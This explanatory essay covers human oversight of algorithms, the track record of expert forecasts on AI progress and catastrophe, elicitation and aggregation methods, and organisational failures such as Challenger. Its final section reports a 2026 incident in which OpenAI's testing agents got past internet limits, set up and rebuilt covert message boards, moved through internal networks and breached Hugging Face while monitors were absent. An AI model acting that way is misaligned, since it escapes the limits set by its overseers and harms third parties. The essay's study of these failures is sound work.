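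In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that such policies require. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, because officials can say that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had little chance of preventing it. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before they can use it.

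Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, concede much of this. They accept that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, and that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by giving someone responsibility without the means to prevent harm. Their reply is to define effective oversight by its results, as a lower likelihood and severity of harm. They also don't leave everything to the person who checks individual outputs. Developers should look for patterns over days or weeks, and compliance officers should be able to demand that a system be retrained. (Laux has gone further in this direction with proposals for institutions that check the overseers too.)

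This answers Green only if somebody measures the results and is willing to withdraw a system that fails. Otherwise an agency can adopt the language of effective oversight as easily as it adopted the human reviewer. A defender of oversight rules could add that even a mediocre reviewer is better than none when errors do serious harm. That is the right comparison if the agency would have used the system anyway. But Green argues that without the promise of a reviewer, the agency might not have been able to use the system at all, and in that case the reviewer should be compared with not using the system.

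EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and having an employee sign off on each decision may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan had depended decisively on the automated score, even though a person had formal power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, with overseers who are fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

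## How accurate expert forecasts about AI are, and how to combine them

A frontier developer has to decide how much security its next model will need, and a legislature may have to write rules that take effect in two years. Both need to know what future models will be able to do and how likely those models are to cause harm. Nobody can measure that before the models are built, so these decisions rest on forecasts.

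A bad forecast can leave a developer unprepared. In a survey about 2025, the median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise it, according to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Many participants had doubted that a model could usefully help people with only basic training in biology. A developer that shared this doubt would have had little reason to prepare safeguards.

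### The Brier score

A single event rarely shows whether a forecast was good, since events with a 30% chance still happen often. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. For each forecast, they take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

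Suppose an expert makes ten forecasts at 95% and seven of them come true. Each success adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so her score is

(7 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 10 ≈ 0.27

If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. She was right about seven events in ten, but she was so overconfident that she would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

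More generally, if a share *q* of the events happen and she gives all of them the probability *p*, her score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, and it disappears when p equals q. She can reduce the second part only by distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Researchers trust this rule because she gets her best expected score by stating what she believes. But the penalty for mistakes about rare events is tiny. If something happens one time in a hundred and she puts it at one in a thousand, her penalty is about 0.00008.

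### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The largest early test of their accuracy was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to Hadshar, who described the tournament's design with the organisers, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who consistently excel in forecasting competitions) took part.

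The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, to what happened on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading and to the date of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

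The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. So they did not underrate new technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute notes that these rules suited many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur.

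Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in that tournament, but this isn't a general pattern. The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests in 2021 and 2022 in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters underestimated progress both times and that experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within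 a few weeks of the survey closing.

This miss looks less dramatic given how small the test was. A reader pointed out in a comment under the report that the set contained only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. The experts were still wrong about the best score of any one model, but the number of problems that at least one AI system could solve had grown by only two.

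In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The longest horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That was about 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

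People who already expected rapid progress did better on benchmarks. The survey about 2025 had 421 participants, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
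|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
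| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were close on three of the five benchmarks and least accurate on cybersecurity. But their revenue forecast was off by almost half, and they expected more public concern than there was. Benchmarks may be easier to predict because people can extend a published trend, while there is less data on AI's effects outside the laboratory.

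### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, explains that they tried to make it as plausible as they could at that level of detail, although any specific story is less likely than a vague one. The same logic applies in the Linda problem. The scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

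The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 early the next year, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable quantity, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, so a pace of 0.5 means that a change predicted to take six months took a year. The overall pace was about 0.65. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

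The figure of 0.65 depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within each category first so that computing power, which accounted for 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the group's model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published graph showed, because the graph contained an error. To its credit, the group disclosed the error and published its calculations, but it was grading its own predictions.

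In August 2026 the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the group had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which may account for part of the increase. The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. That makes them harder to score, because a milestone could come late either because the forecasters were wrong or because somebody slowed progress.

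Other forecasts overestimated the pace of progress by more. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. One commentator gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous unsolved problems in mathematics. None did, so his forecast has a Brier score of 0.36.

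Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work, have moved both earlier and later. On Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, the median forecast in 2020 was that AGI was 50 years away. By February 2025 the median date was 2031, and a year later it was 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. A group's median can move because different people answer, but *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) follows individuals and also shows movement in both directions. Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

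Given this record, a legislature does better to ask who made a forecast, what they were predicting and how similar forecasts by the same people turned out than to assume that AI will always progress faster than forecast. That assumption would have improved most of LEAP's benchmark forecasts but made the predictions in *AI 2027* worse.

### Why experts disagree about catastrophe

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in AI experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. As an example of the disagreement, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave at most 30%.

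Some of this disagreement comes from how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review written for the American research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds similar, the median was 2116. (Language models drafted most of the review, and the human researchers checked it.)

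Wording can't explain the largest gap, which is over human extinction and comparable disasters. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

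In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median worried participant began by giving a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end of the project, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. In odds, the worried group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't what had changed their forecasts.

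Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, which the researchers took as some evidence that the disagreement wasn't simply a failure to listen. The median forecast on both sides was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. The two sides also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds, such as whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer to one of the best of these questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points.

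The two groups differed much more over speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% and 30%. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

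The organisers had picked the participants because they disagreed strongly, and people like that are unusually hard to persuade, so this isn't clear evidence of a failure of reason on either side. Bias may still have played a part, since people who have built a career on a danger have a motive to go on believing in it, and superforecasters may be attached to the habits that made them successful. Most of the worried group came through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, so they don't represent AI experts in general. Researchers in other sciences who work with their opponents also often finish without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

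A single probability can also hide what people disagree about. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose an expert puts the first at 0.05 and the second at 0.15. Her "belief" in the harm is 0.05, and its "plausibility" is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The wide gap shows she has little evidence either way. If another expert answers 0.05 and 0.90, the plausibility is only 0.10, because he thinks the evidence largely rules the harm out. Both might have said "5%" if asked for one number, but a regulator would have much more reason to commission research after hearing the first expert's answers.

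### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

When experts disagree, someone has to turn their answers into something a decision-maker can use. People usually do this in a meeting, where a senior person may speak first and anchor everyone else. Structured elicitation replaces the meeting with a fixed procedure for collecting and combining the experts' judgements.

In the Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, each expert first answers alone. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts revise their answers, again alone, and the facilitator repeats the process until the answers settle. The anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict the head of research without risk.

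In a 1999 review, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. But a group can also converge because its members drift towards the middle without learning anything. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a paper on treating a childbirth injury, criticises Delphi and committees for trying to remove uncertainty by making experts agree. In the AI debate, forcing experts with estimates of 0.12% and 20% to agree would hide how far apart they are, which is what a regulator most needs to know.

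The IDEA protocol lets the experts go on disagreeing. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and the probability that the truth lies in that range.
2. The experts see one another's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks for reasons and contrary evidence.
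3. Each expert makes a second estimate in private.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates with a formula, often a simple average.

In the IDEA protocol, experts give their lowest and highest estimates before their best guess, to avoid the anchoring problem in the Reactor Safety Study. They discuss their estimates mainly to clear up misunderstandings. For example, if one expert counts a failed attempt as a "cyberattack" and another doesn't, they are estimating different things.

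IDEA's developers have tried it mostly on questions about ecology and geopolitics whose answers become known within months or years. Before a release, a frontier AI company could use the same steps to estimate how many serious misuse reports a model will cause in its first six months, then compare the estimate with the outcome.

### Cooke's classical model

Simple averages count a poor forecaster as much as a good one. Roger Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on questions with known answers. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* distinguishes target questions, which nobody can yet answer, from calibration questions, which are closely related but have answers that the analysts know or will soon learn. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, for instance, the experts estimated past changes in food prices before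 they estimated future ones.

For every question, an expert usually gives three numbers, as *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* explains: a 5th percentile, a 50th and a 95th. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true values will fall below her lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. The analysts compare these expected shares (p) with the shares that actually occurred (s) over N calibration questions, by calculating

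D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Statisticians calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is good, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would rarely get a D this large.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. It measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with an even spread over all the values under consideration. Analysts give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off, as *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* explains. They weight the others in proportion to the product of their two scores.

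Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions by giving ranges. Ana's ranges cover about 5% of the possible values, Ben's cover 15%, and Chloe's cover 40%.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Ben | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 0.95 | 76% |
| Chloe | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 24% |

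About nine of Ana's ten ranges should have contained the true value, but only four did. Her D is about 15. A calibrated expert would score that high roughly twice in a thousand tries, a probability of 0.002, so a cut-off of 0.05 excludes her. Chloe is well calibrated but gives wide ranges. Ben gets most of the weight because his ranges are narrower and almost always contained the true value.

Now the analysts ask how many companies will report a certain kind of AI-assisted attack next year. Ana's answers imply a 60% chance that more than 100 will, Ben's imply 10% and Chloe's imply 20%. The equal-weight average is 30%. The weighted average is 0.76 × 10% + 0.24 × 20%, or about 12%.

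Ana could not have made up for her low calibration score by being more specific. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization project about foodborne disease, notes that even a twofold difference in information scores is very noticeable. Calibration scores vary far more, and Ben's is more than 300 times Ana's.

Whether performance weights help on new questions is harder to establish, because the answers to the target questions usually stay unknown for years. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this by holding back some calibration questions from 33 studies and using the rest to set the weights. On the held-back questions, the weighted combinations beat equal ones in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration and information. This is good evidence, though Cooke invented the method. The gain came mostly from narrower ranges.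 Equal weighting was better calibrated on the held-back questions, and a regulator worried about bad surprises may prefer it for that reason.

AI suits this method in one respect, because benchmarks produce new calibration questions every few months. Hundreds of people answer them for LEAP, but its published summaries mostly give medians, which count every forecaster equally regardless of past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the panel's most accurate forecasters and see what they believe on other topics, which would be a step towards weighting forecasts by past accuracy.

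### Tournaments and prediction markets

A forecasting tournament gives many people the same precisely worded questions, lets them update their answers until a deadline, and scores them when the results are in. This gives participants feedback that most experts never get, shows the organisers who is good at forecasting, and produces a combined forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that in the 2022 tournament, taking the median of participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The medians were probably more accurate than assuming nothing would change, but they did not beat extending the trend line. A developer that wants to predict next year's benchmark scores should therefore extend the trend line first, then ask its experts why the trend might break.

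Prediction markets use money instead of scores. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If it costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 50%, she expects to make 20 cents by buying it, and purchases like hers push the price up. The price therefore works as a rough group probability, and it reacts within minutes to news that an annual survey would miss for months. (Metaculus also combines many people's forecasts, but it scores them without having them trade contracts.)

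Prediction markets are poorly suited to forecasting distant events. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in 20 years is worth about 46 cents today, so the market price would imply a probability of about 46% even for an event that was certain to happen. The problem is worse for questions about extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. Sarma and colleagues add that few people trade on long-term questions, so a wealthy investor in AI companies could move the price to influence public opinion. Markets also need questions that someone can settle. "Will AGI exist by 2033?" has to be replaced with a list of specific tests, and passing them is usually easier than achieving AGI.

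One way to reward people for answers nobody can check is to pay them for predicting what others will say. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) used this method in an expert survey on whether computers could have conscious experiences. The AI researchers and policy experts surveyed guessed that their group's median probability of such computers by 2040 would be 32%, but it was 50%. The method makes people think carefully, but it rewards them for knowing what their colleagues think, and those colleagues may all be wrong.

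A prediction of how many colleagues will choose a scenario is also easy to misread as the probability of that scenario. LEAP asked for such predictions about AI progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics objected to how it had presented the answers, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* also criticised LEAP for making panellists choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress, with no option to answer "none of these".

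### AI systems as forecasters

Language models have become much better forecasters since 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives models and people questions about events that have not happened yet. This avoids what *AIA Forecaster* (2025) calls foreknowledge bias, where a model tested on past events may already have read what happened. When ForecastBench began, the best models did about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than superforecasters, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024).

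By October 2025 the models had overtaken the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In the summer of 2026 the institute announced that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically level with superforecasters. The Cassi system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also one of the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events.

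"Statistically level" means that the difference could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presents the result cautiously. The main weakness is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and this estimate gets less reliable every month. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

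Other comparisons are less favourable to AI. On Metaculus, AI systems were close to the site's combined public forecast in May 2026 but still far behind its professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the ForecastBench questions with known answers lean towards the shortest time spans and towards questions generated from data series, which suit AI systems. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

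AI forecasters are attractive for oversight because a regulator could ask them a thousand questions a week about incidents, benchmark scores and company behaviour, while a panel of experts might answer only twenty. But the regulator would have to be careful about asking a developer's current model whether that developer's next model is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and this seems to apply to AI forecasters too.

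### Does skill carry over to rare disasters?

All of these methods use questions whose answers are already known to estimate who is reliable. The main objection to using them for AI catastrophe is that skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may have little to do with skill at predicting unprecedented events. The 2022 tournament gives this objection some support. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 answered questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

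That result shows that a track record can't yet settle who is right about catastrophe, though short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions. If the best forecasters had agreed about the risk, a regulator would have had a reason to side with them. The result also rests on only 38 questions, few of which were about AI.

The Brier score can't quickly show whose forecasts of a rare catastrophe are better, either. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe in a given year is 1%. Compared with a forecaster who says 1% every year, one who says 0.1% has an expected yearly penalty that is 0.00008 higher, and one who says 5% has a penalty that is 0.0016 higher. In most decades no catastrophe happens, so the forecaster who says 0.1% scores better than the other two even though she understated the risk tenfold, and someone who says 0% scores better still.

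One reply is to break the distant question into nearer ones, such as whether an AI system will evade a shutdown in a test by 2030. People can practise predicting these, which they can't do with extinction, and a regulator can see who gets them right. The 2023 collaboration tried this and found that the nearer questions explained little of the disagreement, though its organisers concede that others may find better questions. More of the tournament's questions will be answered in 2030, which should show whether people who were accurate over two or three years are still accurate over eight.

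A second reply is that without an explicit forecast, even a weak one, people usually rely on an unstated one. A developer that releases a model has in effect judged the risk to be acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a number. Writing down the number at least lets other people ask how it was reached. But a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. An estimate of 0.12% is worth little if there is a much larger chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

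Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for a range of futures instead of trying to find the right probability, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. They suggest deciding in advance which observations would prompt a change of plan, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. This is sensible for preparations that are cheap or useful in any case, but it helps less with expensive ones. A government that thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% should be willing to delay a profitable technology for years, and one that thinks it is 0.12% might not be, so the two would still disagree about how to respond to the same observation.

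## How warnings get lost inside organisations

In a large organisation, the person who notices a problem is often not the person who decides what to do about it, so a warning can get lost between them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many famous disasters happened this way, including Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. In most of these disasters, somebody knew about the hazard beforehand and the organisation didn't act, though people tend to remember them as freak accidents.

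### The Challenger launch

NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber O-rings should have sealed it in. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch on a conference call with NASA. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the O-rings would fail. NASA officials challenged their reasoning, Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection, and the launch went ahead.

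The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA had handled the O-rings over several years, she rejected the explanation that managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) stress her finding in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Vaughan called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed.

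The shuttle's O-rings were not meant to erode at all. When engineers found erosion after earlier flights, they documented it openly. But those shuttles had come back, so NASA took the flights as evidence that it could accept some erosion. The next damaged ring then looked familiar. Each safe return made the next flight easier to approve, and nobody had to break a rule because NASA had relaxed its standard for erosion.

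The burden of proof also shifted. At first, people who wanted to launch had to show that the shuttle was safe, but after several delays, people who wanted to stop had to show that it was unsafe. This shift matters most when there is little evidence. No shuttle had launched in such cold, so the Thiokol engineers couldn't prove that the O-rings would fail, and nobody else could prove that they would hold. Under the original rule, Challenger would not have launched without proof that it was safe.

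Some of the information never reached the people who needed it. Kroll and colleagues note that people in scattered teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but the organisation never put their knowledge together. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials with final authority over the launch didn't know that Thiokol had initially advised against launching.

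The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The managers may have believed their own figure, which would mean they had heard very little from their engineers.

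The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger's last could not have justified the managers' estimate that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of 24 flights without a loss was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was about 99.98%. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers', which gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' estimate. A loss on the 25th flight was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

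### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on Challenger and other accidents, and argue that all four operate in frontier AI companies.

Production pressure is the incentive to cut back anything that slows work, including safety checks. Frontier developers compete for customers, and their governments treat AI as a contest between the United States and China. Under this pressure, anyone who wants to run an evaluation that might delay a release has to justify the delay.

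Past success creates false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, as an AI developer might after ten safe releases. NASA's past flights were weak evidence of safety even though it flew much the same spacecraft each time. Past AI releases are even weaker evidence, because a new model is usually more capable than the last.

Structural secrecy occurs when the division of labour and the chain of command, rather than a cover-up, keep information away from people who could use it. Barkett and colleagues' main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, because they couldn't treat every one as a crisis. When a relief valve stuck open, they faced a confusing combination of readings that their training hadn't covered, and they misjudged what was happening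 in the reactor. In an AI company, a safety team's findings may similarly stay in a document that the people planning the release never read.

Independent oversight erodes when a regulator comes to trust a company so much that it stops checking, as American regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Barkett and colleagues consider this erosion perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI. "Erosion" may be the wrong word, though, because AI developers have mostly written and enforced their own safety policies from the start, and there was little independent oversight to erode.

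The evidence that AI companies are normalizing deviance is mostly indirect. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned in protest and to developers that revised their safety policies, but they concede that a company learning from experience might look much the same. They suggest looking at what happened before each policy change, since a company that is learning should change its policies after it discovers something about safety, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen them after a competitor acts. They have not yet run this test.

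They also concede that AI developers think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. They answer that awareness doesn't help if the structure stays the same, though they admit this is hard to verify.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. Its staff had several chances to notice that this wasn't working.

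OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced the alert to agents using the message board to move through the company's network, but those on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

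On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one route the agents had used and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. But the leaders of the response didn't know that the board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The company resumed the evaluations, on 7 July according to CyberScoop. The agents soon set up another board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

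Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting down the evaluation. By 20 July it had worked out that the intruders were its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

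Structural secrecy fits this sequence best. OpenAI itself says that one team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet, but that the leaders who handled the outage six weeks later lacked the information to recognise that it was more than a broken service.

False assurance is plausible but harder to establish. By 27 June, some staff had known for about a month that agents were getting past their limits, and nothing terrible had happened. However, OpenAI's summary doesn't show why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue or whether they had heard about the events in May, and it contains no direct evidence that a deadline influenced them. Two months is also short for normalization, which took years at NASA. The decision on 27 June resembles one step in that process, in which people examine an anomaly and judge it acceptable, but it isn't enough to show a gradual drift.

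OpenAI ran the tests itself, without independent oversight and under weaker safeguards than it applies to its products. It already used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because during the investigation the company tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour it had discovered.

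### Separating the record from hindsight

Knowing how July ended makes the warnings in May and June seem more obvious than they were, as hindsight did for the people who judged the flooded drawbridge. Some accounts of the incident also go further than OpenAI's summary. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew" in late May that models were reaching the open internet, when one team had seen it. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* claims that a team decided not to interfere and not to tell its superiors. OpenAI's summary establishes what the team saw and what some leaders later didn't know, which is consistent with a decision to stay quiet but also with a message that nobody understood.

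OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. It wrote in the technical report, which Axios quotes, that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its summary, published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

It is fairer to judge the staff by standards the company already had. OpenAI had switched off internet access for many of these runs, so an agent that got online in one of them had broken a limit set by the company. Staff could have recognised that this was worth reporting without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face.

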